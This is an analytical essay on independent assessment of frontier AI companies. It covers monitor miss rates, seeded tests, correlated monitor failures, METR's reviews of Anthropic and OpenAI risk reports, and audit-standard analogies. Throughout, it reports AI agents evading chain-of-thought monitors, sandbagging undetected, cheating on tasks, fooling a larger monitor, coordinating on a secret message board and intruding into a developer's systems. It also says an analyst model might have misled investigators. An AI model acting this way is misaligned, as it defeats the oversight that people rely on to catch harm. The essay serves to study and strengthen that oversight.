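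When GPT-5 was the agent, at high reasoning effort, the monitors caught an average of 52% of the side tasks it completed when they saw only its outputs, and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. The difference was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and the monitors caught it very often anyway.

Monitors caught more when they were more capable, and less when the agents they watched were more capable. Because a miss rate depends on both models, a developer that quotes one for its monitor should say which agent the monitor was watching. METR hopes eventually to work out how much weaker, and so cheaper, a monitor can be than the model it watches.

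The monitors often detected the relevant action but classified it as acceptable. In one run, GPT-4o detected that the agent had run a tool that searches for security holes, but classified this as a possible way of approaching the main task. An assessor who finds such a case knows that the monitor had the evidence, so more logging wouldn't fix the problem, but better instructions may.

METR calls the work early-stage. It covered only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and few of the agents seriously tried to hide what they were doing. A more skilful agent would presumably have evaded the monitors more often. METR also says it could have instructed its monitors better, which would have raised the catch rates. The 80% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real system.

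A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms in five months at the imaginary company, or more than 300 a day. The company's monitor raises 2,000 alerts in that time, of which 1,920 are false, so its false-alarm rate is about 0.2%. A monitor that catches 80% of violations at the looser threshold will catch fewer at the stricter one, sometimes far fewer. The assessor therefore has to measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the company uses.

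Seeds can also show whether people cope with the alerts. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, the version of the investigators' report on the forum LessWrong, worries about employees who each handle alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents. Such an employee would read a model's summary of a long transcript, which may describe the agent's conduct too favorably. If a company works this way, its employees should see the seeds in the same kind of summary.

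### Two monitors

Companies can add a second monitor. If each monitor misses 10% of violations and their errors are independent, both will miss the same violation 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same violations, the pair still misses 10%. Most pairs will probably fall somewhere in between.

Two monitors can miss the same violations even when different companies built them separately, because some violations are harder to spot than others. Suppose each monitor catches every ordinary violation but misses half of the most difficult fifth, or 10% of all violations. Even if each monitor's misses within that fifth are random, both will miss a quarter of it, or 5% of all violations. That is five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all violations.

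In METR's transcripts, different monitors sometimes failed on the same run. Every monitor gave one run a low suspicion score. In another, GPT-5 at medium and at high reasoning effort neither flagged nor mentioned in its reviews behaviour that METR thought a person would probably have found suspicious. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's models to monitor GPT-5 when its reasoning was visible, so the experiment doesn't show whether another developer's model would have caught what they missed.

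An assessor can measure the overlap in two monitors' misses by running the same seeds through both. If each misses 30 out of 300, both would miss about three of the same seeds if their misses were independent. If the assessor finds 20 that both miss, the pair has a miss rate of about 6.7%, and the second monitor has removed only a third of the misses. If either monitor can trigger an alert, the second also adds false alarms, and two monitors like the imaginary company's could raise up to 3,840 between them.

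Monitors that use different evidence should miss fewer of the same harmful acts. For example, one might read the agent's reasoning while another checks only network connections. Both will still miss a harmful act that leaves no trace in either place.

### Carrying an old test forward

Seeded tests take time, so a company that has passed one will want the result to last. Benchmarking, a rule in Appendix B of the PCAOB's standard, seems to fit. It lets financial auditors rely on an old test of a fully automated control as a baseline. The auditor must verify that the program hasn't changed and keep testing the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations, which must be effective.

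Benchmarking works best for stable programs with a reliable record of their last compilation, such as purchased software whose code the customer can't modify. However, according to the standard, a program may depend on other files. For instance, a program that calculates interest needs a correct table of rates.

Baselines expire, though the PCAOB sets no fixed interval for renewing them. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, says that three years is generally considered appropriate. It also says that some controls, typically those in high-risk areas such as revenue, are unsuitable for benchmarking.

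A learned monitor could meet most of the formal conditions. The company could freeze the underlying model, its instructions and its threshold, take a digital fingerprint of each, and prove to the assessor a year later that nothing had changed. If the company rents the model from another developer, it would need a guarantee that the developer won't update the model.

But the proof is less useful than it would be for an accounting program, whose rule will be as correct for next year's invoices as for this year's. A learned monitor's miss rate is measured on one collection of runs and applies to other runs only if they are similar. When the company replaces its agents with a newer model, the same monitor reads different output, so the measured miss rate may no longer apply.

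The PCAOB's benchmarking standard already addresses this problem. When auditors decide whether to renew a baseline, they must consider whether the control is sensitive to business factors that may have changed. The standard's example is a program that assumes a file contains only positive amounts. It stops being effective once staff begin to post credits, even though its code is the same. A careful auditor could apply that provision to a monitor. But such changes are occasional in accounting, whereas new models arrive every few weeks or months. The auditor would have to renew the baseline each time, so benchmarking would save very little work.

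Agents, unlike invoices, can also adapt to the monitor. METR's report for September to November 2025 mentions a small model that learned to fool a much larger monitor after training directly against it. A developer might accidentally cause something similar if the monitor's verdicts influenced the training of its next model.

Part of the audit rule is still useful. If the seeds are stored transcripts and the monitor hasn't changed, running them again will produce nearly the same result, so the assessor can skip the rerun. The time is better spent on new seeds generated by the newest agent.

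### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a baseline can go out of date. In its *Progress Report* for March to June, METR had concluded that monitoring the reasoning of the most advanced models was likely to work, because those models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Part of the evidence was that the companies' best models at the time couldn't do long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

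On 3 September OpenAI announced that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect from what it writes and does. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Forkast reports that when Astra was instructed to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught less than 11% of cases, down from nearly 100%.

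Suppose an assessor had tested such a monitor on an earlier model in the summer, found that it caught all 299 seeds, and applied the result to Astra. The assessor would have reported a miss rate under 1%, but the monitor's true miss rate on Astra under those adversarial conditions would have been 89% or more.

That is close to a worst case. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI's real monitors read the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, so they should do better than a monitor that sees only the reasoning. But The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes a statement in the system card that monitorability was significantly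 lower across most output lengths, even with the full context.

Readable reasoning matters more for detecting some harms than others. Deleting a database is visible in an agent's actions, but an agent that deliberately does badly on a test may leave no evidence except a wrong answer, which looks just like an ordinary mistake. Losing readable reasoning is therefore especially serious for this kind of misbehaviour.

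It also complicates comparisons between models. When OpenAI reran its staff's coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour, a catch rate of about 42% for Astra would explain the whole difference. OpenAI's adversarial results don't show that the catch rate fell like this in ordinary work, and its other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved. Still, fewer flags are good evidence of better behaviour only if someone has measured the catch rate on both models.

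Knowing about a monitor can change what a model writes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that telling Astra about a monitor can lead it to shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. Seeded tests should therefore include runs where the agent knows about the monitor, since a company is unlikely to keep the monitor secret for long.

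Monitorability may decline further. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run computation through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more work before it writes a word. Some safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies may take the technique further until nobody can follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is a core research goal, but that the field also needs ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought.

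### Assessors who use AI to read the evidence

Assessors face the same difficulty when they use AI to read a developer's records. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes an early case, in which an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many instances of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR supported this conclusion with OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model.

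The investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI much more heavily. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' secret message board and the 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning.

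Three investigators working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, which is under seven minutes per transcript even if they read none of the messages from the board. The agents ran for days, so the investigators had little choice but to delegate reading to AI. That AI use would have cost about $400,000 at public prices, according to a reader's summary on LessWrong. OpenAI covered that cost but did not pay the investigators a fee.

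The investigators reported clear drawbacks to the delegation, writing that the AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, said that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Each agent could read only a tiny fraction of the material. The three investigators learned about the false outputs in the transcripts only on their last visit, when they had much fuller data, and their understanding of what the agents had been trying to do changed greatly in those final days.

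The main analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had an unusual conflict of interest, because it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident. As noze quotes the report, the investigators could not rule out that Sol "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture", though they found no specific evidence that it had. But in one case an analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. A second agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too bad.

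The investigation was also narrow in scope, covering how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. The agreement with OpenAI excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

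In July, METR had set out questions that a thorough investigation should answer, including, according to The Decoder, which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. The August team couldn't test the second question on the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The report is therefore good evidence of what many of the agents did and wrote during one week, but much weaker evidence of why they were disposed to do it.

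### Checking an AI's analysis

The investigators checked the most important claims by hand, and asked the AI agents to set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to follow. An assessor can start the same way. Each claim should come with a quotation and its exact location, so that a person can read it in context in the original record. This check catches invented or exaggerated claims, but not events that the agents never mentioned.

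To look for omissions, people have to read a random sample of the transcripts in which the AI found nothing, without seeing its summary. Long transcripts are slow to read, so the sample will be small. The assessor can also seed copies of the records with known events before the analysis begins. If the assessor plants 59 events and the AI finds them all, its miss rate for events of that kind is probably under 5%.

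Counts need a different check, in which a person independently classifies a random sample of the cases. Suppose an AI sorts a thousand agents by their reason for joining an attack, and a person who classifies 100 of them, chosen at random, disagrees with ten of the AI's labels. The AI's error rate is then probably between about 5% and 18%. Errors on that scale could easily change which of two motives was more common if the AI reported them at 32% and 28%, but not if it reported them at 60% and 15%.

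A second AI opinion is worth less than it seems, particularly when it comes from the same family of models. The reviewer of the deceptive episode made the account worse. Readers on LessWrong asked whether the investigators could have used another developer's model, which they said was unclear from the report. A model with no connection to the incident should at least have been less likely to protect its participants. An assessor can use disagreements between two unrelated models to decide which transcripts to read first, but the models may still have made the same mistake where they agree.

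These checks cannot make up for missing data. Some communication connected with the attack was missing from the datasets that the investigators received. Before analysing such data, an assessor should check the number of runs, their dates and the gaps between messages against records from other systems, and ask the developer to explain any differences.

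## What have outside reviews found, and how much assurance do they give?

Few assessors have had as much raw data as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. More often, a developer writes a report arguing that its models pose little risk, and an assessor reads it, asks questions and publishes its conclusions. METR has published several such reviews since October 2025, most of them about Anthropic. It has usually agreed with the developer, so the value of a review depends largely on METR's reasons for agreeing.

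In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR separately rates whether the reasoning for each main claim holds up, whether Anthropic explained its evidence adequately, and whether METR agrees with the claim. Because METR has evidence of its own, it sometimes agrees with a claim while faulting Anthropic's evidence.

### Reviewing a test method

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. Before releasing it in 2025, OpenAI trained it as an attacker might, then tested whether it had become dangerous enough in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, to count as "High" capability under the company's safety framework. Repeating this training would have taken a lot of resources, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead.

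METR (2025) received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts from o4-mini, another model that OpenAI had trained in this way. OpenAI wanted only recommendations about catastrophic risk that would strengthen the simulated attack or add tests, and that its staff could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR kept its conclusions but, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to differences between the published paper and a confidential draft.

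METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not already scored above experts. OpenAI fixed faults that had made scores too high and reran all the models. It also took METR's advice to train the attacking version on material more like the test.

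METR also wanted clear criteria for counting a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the danger more accurately, but couldn't check whether the result crossed the company's threshold. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR considers the recommendation about criteria only partly addressed.

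### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Anthropic asked METR to judge a whole argument as well as a method. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 28 October 2025) concluded that the Claude models then in use posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions. It then considered nine ways a model could do such damage, such as by poisoning its successors' training data.

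METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed about two months of exchanges with Anthropic. METR could read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal Anthropic review, samples from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence behind the company's judgement that Opus 4 had not reached a higher level of autonomy. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had completed only one interview by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is very little evidence.

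The checklist still exposed an error in Anthropic's first answer, which said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up.

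METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing anything that Anthropic's tests would reveal. METR also thought Anthropic had understated how much the model's awareness of being tested could distort the results. It didn't consider these problems dangerous in this case, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. During the review, METR's list of objections shrank from six significant and 17 minor issues to three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and acknowledged that its methods would fail if a developer tried to game the review.

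The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared five passages that it had cut from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, which METR hopes to remove from future agreements. METR published two versions because Anthropic had revised its report after reading a draft of the first. The second version omits two significant and six minor issues.

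METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections: Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, and Anthropic had little evidence to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests, though it had "mostly agreed" with a similar claim about Opus 4.

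Because Opus 4.6 was known to cheat on tasks, METR thought it might have other faults, perhaps worse, that the alignment tests hadn't caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR's software and checks for cheating differed between the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

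METR learned of further weaknesses from Anthropic's private answers. Anthropic said that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and that the reported score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic had also scanned its training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. The scan failed on 4% of the tasks, and staff then did a basic check of those by hand.

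METR said it would have been less confident in its verdict if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers who assess a model before its release don't have that evidence. The absence of major incidents is also weaker evidence about sabotage than about most other dangers, since a competent saboteur would avoid causing a visible incident.

### The survey of sixteen employees

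In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). The models already scored near the top of most of its tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools.

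Three employees had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, and METR wrote in its March review that all five had changed them to negative ones. By the time METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May, it had learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Fifteen employees had put the chance below 50%, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one, a mistake that METR had missed in its first review.

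A bigger problem with the survey was its lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen it, so even 16 such answers couldn't show that the chance was very low. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the company put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

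METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which treated full automation of AI research as the danger point. Progress could become much faster and bring the same risks before then, if AI carried out all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the original report inadequate to establish this. METR would likely have disagreed if it had relied on that report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible public reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

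METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It called no issue in this review critical, but said that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers fell short. A reader who sees that METR found no critical issues could easily think Anthropic's evidence was sound, although METR had rejected it as insufficient.

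### Four companies at once

METR ran its own tests for its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, rather than starting from a developer's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved the non-public facts it could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself.

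METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate by themselves and nobody there knows about it or has allowed it. It asked whether the agents had a motive for starting one, the ability to do it and an opportunity. It concluded that between 16 February and 16 March, the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially in the following months.

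Some of the evidence did not depend on the companies' own accounts. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to test the monitoring of its agents and, according to METR, got past the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they would read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. A review of Anthropic's written description would have been much less likely to produce these findings.

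Each company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named joined and then left. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered a removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with them. The review is informative about the industry as a whole, but much less useful for judging which of the four companies has the weakest controls.

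### Evidence that readers cannot see

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had internal test scores, data on training, and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's central estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

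Readers can inspect the trend in benchmark scores, but not most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have read the same material differently, and 80,000 Hours reports that METR admits readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

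METR used the same access to review Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company wrote that its models hadn't yet sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

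80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches the two-years-in-one point. If METR is right and Anthropic is wrong about where the company stands, those measures may be late.

Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another section of the same risk report, on misalignment, with far less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. So even two METR reviews of one report can differ greatly in how much work went into them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say over the company's board, can request an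 outside review of the risk report but had not done so.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants use two levels of assurance to tell readers how much work supports a conclusion. ISAE 3000, the international standard, defines these levels for matters other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions or privacy controls.

For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively, such as "In our opinion, the controls operated effectively." For limited assurance, the assessor does less work and accepts a higher risk of error, but must still do enough for the conclusion to be meaningful to the reader. The conclusion is then worded negatively, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the controls did not operate effectively."

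The imaginary company claims that staff opened every alert within an hour. To give limited assurance on that claim, an assessor might interview the analysts, read the procedure, compare monthly totals and follow up on anything odd. To give reasonable assurance, the assessor would also check that the list of alerts was complete, test a sample from the whole period and redo some of the analysts' work.

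METR doesn't classify its reviews as limited or reasonable assurance, so readers have to judge which is the better fit. For the most part, METR read material, asked questions, and followed up on what looked wrong, which is closer to limited assurance. Its conclusion, "We agree that the risk is low", is nonetheless worded positively, as a reasonable assurance conclusion would be.

Strictly, the reviews may not qualify for either level of assurance. ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria, which would lead two competent assessors with the same evidence to similar conclusions, and "very low but not negligible" isn't such a criterion. METR complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 lacked dangerous goals.

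### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale made for AI developers, which also covers how far the assessor has to trust the company.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The assessor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The assessor also looks at risks across the company as a whole.
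- **AAL-3** continues in the same direction, so the assessor takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4** is high enough for the assessor to rule out significant deception by the company.

Access should grow with the level, and could include models' inner workings, the training process, records of computing use and governance, and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some assessors helped write the scale that others may use to judge them.

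The placements below are again judgements, except that Brundage and colleagues themselves put the best practice of January 2026 at AAL-1.

| METR's work | Nearest ISAE 3000 level | Nearest AAL | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss method, October 2025 | None | Below AAL-1 | Advice on a method, with no verdict on the model |
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Limited | AAL-1 | Company's documents and answers, plus one interview |
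| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Limited | AAL-1 | Company's answers, plus METR's own tests of the model |
| Automated R&D section, May 2026 | Limited, for the conclusion only | AAL-1 | METR found the company's evidence inadequate |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Limited | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 | Four whole companies, internal models and METR's own tests |
| R&D acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Limited | AAL-1, with access closer to AAL-2 | 11 weeks of internal data, but on one question |

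The Frontier Risk Report is the hardest to assign an assurance level. It covers companies instead of single models, and METR relied on its own tests for much of it, which is what AAL-2 calls for. But the companies supplied most of the information about their monitoring, and any of them could have quietly withdrawn from the pilot. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

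None of this work comes near AAL-4, so a reader has to assume the companies did not seriously mislead METR. No evidence suggests they did. The error about pressure on the chain of thought looks like an honest mistake, because Anthropic investigated and reported it. But METR learned about it from Anthropic, and a single interview would probably not have exposed it if the company had repeated its first answer.

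### What is agreement worth?

Despite these limits, METR stands by its findings and calls the Frontier Risk Report "an excellent step forward" towards assessments that others can repeat. On this view, an expert's agreement with a developer's conclusion is useful even if the developer chose much of the evidence, because the expert has still searched the argument for errors and reported them. But a reader who commented on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. If so, a developer can gain credibility from a well-known evaluator's name without anyone having verified the developer's claims.

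The reviews led to changes. Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained its models, and METR noted that the company had suggested steps to reduce such pressure on the reasoning of future models. OpenAI improved a biology test and strengthened its simulated attack. METR also found the missing answer in Anthropic's survey and expected the company to correct its summary. These were real errors and weaknesses, some of them in evidence that the developer's conclusion depended on.

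However, none of these corrections led a developer to reverse its conclusion about risk. Some of METR's objections disappeared because Anthropic rewrote its report, which does not make a model safer. METR's recommendations about controls are a better test of whether reviews reduce risk. In March, METR urged Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. If Anthropic did so, the change probably improved safety more than the removal of eight objections did.

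A rough calculation shows how much agreement can be worth. Suppose one in ten developers' reports reaches a wrong conclusion, and a reviewer agrees with 95% of the correct ones. If the reviewer would spot half of the wrong ones, then:

chance that a report is wrong despite the reviewer's agreement = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%

The review has cut the chance of error almost in half. If the reviewer can spot only one wrong report in five because the developer chose the evidence, the chance falls only from 10% to 8.6%. To bring it close to 1%, the reviewer would have to spot about nine in ten. So a reviewer's agreement gives some assurance when the developer selected the evidence, but a reader who treats it as verification will be far too confident.

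A company's power to veto publication doesn't weaken a single published agreement, as long as the company didn't soften the wording, because the reviewer would have agreed either way. But it makes a run of agreements much less informative about developers in general, since companies could have blocked unfavourable reviews. METR could tell the public throughout that it was reviewing Anthropic's February report, so readers might have noticed if no review had appeared. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report could withdraw without the public being told, so readers didn't have that protection.

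Who chooses the questions can matter as much as who chooses the evidence. For example, METR's most valuable correction came from a checklist it wrote itself. In the same review, METR asked Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change its conclusion if the results were different. If developers did this before deciding what to share, a reviewer could request that evidence first and publicly report any refusal.

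## When should reliance on earlier results be withdrawn?

About two months after publishing its first review, METR learned about the missing answer in Anthropic's survey. By then, readers already had the wrong version. An assessor in that position has to consider withdrawing reliance, which means deciding that some of the evidence in a report no longer supports its conclusion and telling the report's users.

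A result may have been wrong when the assessor issued it. For example, the assessor may have reported that a monitor receives every command when commands from one tool never reached it. A result may also have been right at the time but have since expired, because the company has replaced the monitor that the assessor tested. Or a result may well be true but nobody can now confirm it, perhaps because the company has deleted the logs or because agents could edit them.

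How readers should handle their past decisions depends on which of these has happened. Suppose a hospital let the imaginary company's agents into its network in April because of a favourable report in March. If the report was wrong in March, the hospital should search its records for damage since April. If the report expired in June, the hospital only has to look at what has happened since then. If nobody can check the report any more, the hospital should look for other evidence and limit the agents' access until it has some.

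### What financial auditors do

The PCAOB's *AS 2905* covers facts that come to light after an auditor has signed a report but that may have existed at its date. The auditor has no duty to go looking for them. But if information arrives that the auditor would have investigated during the audit, the auditor should:

1. Find out whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the report's date. The auditor discusses the matter with management, and with the board if appropriate, and asks for their cooperation.
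2. Ask whether the facts would have affected the report, and whether anyone who is relying on it, or is likely to, would consider them important. The older the accounts, the less likely this is.
3. If the answer to both is yes, advise the company to tell those people. If the effect is quickly clear, the company and the auditor issue revised accounts and a revised report, or make the correction in the next ones if these are about to appear. If the investigation will take a long time, the company tells people now that they should not rely on the old report.
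4. Check that the company has done this. If it refuses, the auditor informs every board member, then notifies the regulators and everyone known to be relying on the report.

The auditor's notice should be factual and avoid comment on anyone's motives. If the company has obstructed the investigation, the auditor can leave out the details and state only that information has come up which, if true, means nobody should rely on the report. The auditor may do this only if he or she believes the accounts are likely to be misleading.

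ISA 560, the international standard, addresses much the same questions. O'Reilly's *AU-C 560 Subsequent Events and Subsequently Discovered Facts* reproduces an American definition, which covers facts that "may have caused" the auditor to revise the report. The word "may" sets a low bar for starting an inquiry, which would suit AI assessments because the importance of a new fact is often unclear at first. PCAOB's *AI 22*, an interpretation of the standard, covers auditors who have resigned or been dismissed before the information arrives. Many AI assessors will be in a similar position, since their engagements last only weeks or months.

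The auditor's own work can also prove inadequate. Under the new version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, due to take effect on 15 December 2026, an auditor who lacked sufficient evidence for an opinion must obtain it or act to prevent further reliance on the report. This is the closest rule to what an AI assessor needs when a result cannot be checked, although it was written for evidence the auditor never had, not for evidence that has since become doubtful.

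Neither standard covers expiry, because an opinion on a company's 2025 accounts will always be about that year. But people use a safety test to judge what a system will do next month. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when a key condition is no longer met.

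### Triggers and responses

The table adapts these rules to AI. Its last row covers arguments from inability, which are arguments that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause the harm in question.

| Trigger | Reason | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A safeguard may work on one model and fail on another | Keep the result for the old version; rerun the main tests before applying it to the new one |
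| Changed monitor or permission | A new threshold changes what the monitor flags, and a new permission allows harm that nobody tested | Retest the affected claim and keep the others |
| Incident that the control should have stopped | The failure may reveal a wider gap | Suspend reliance on the control at once; establish the cause and when it began |
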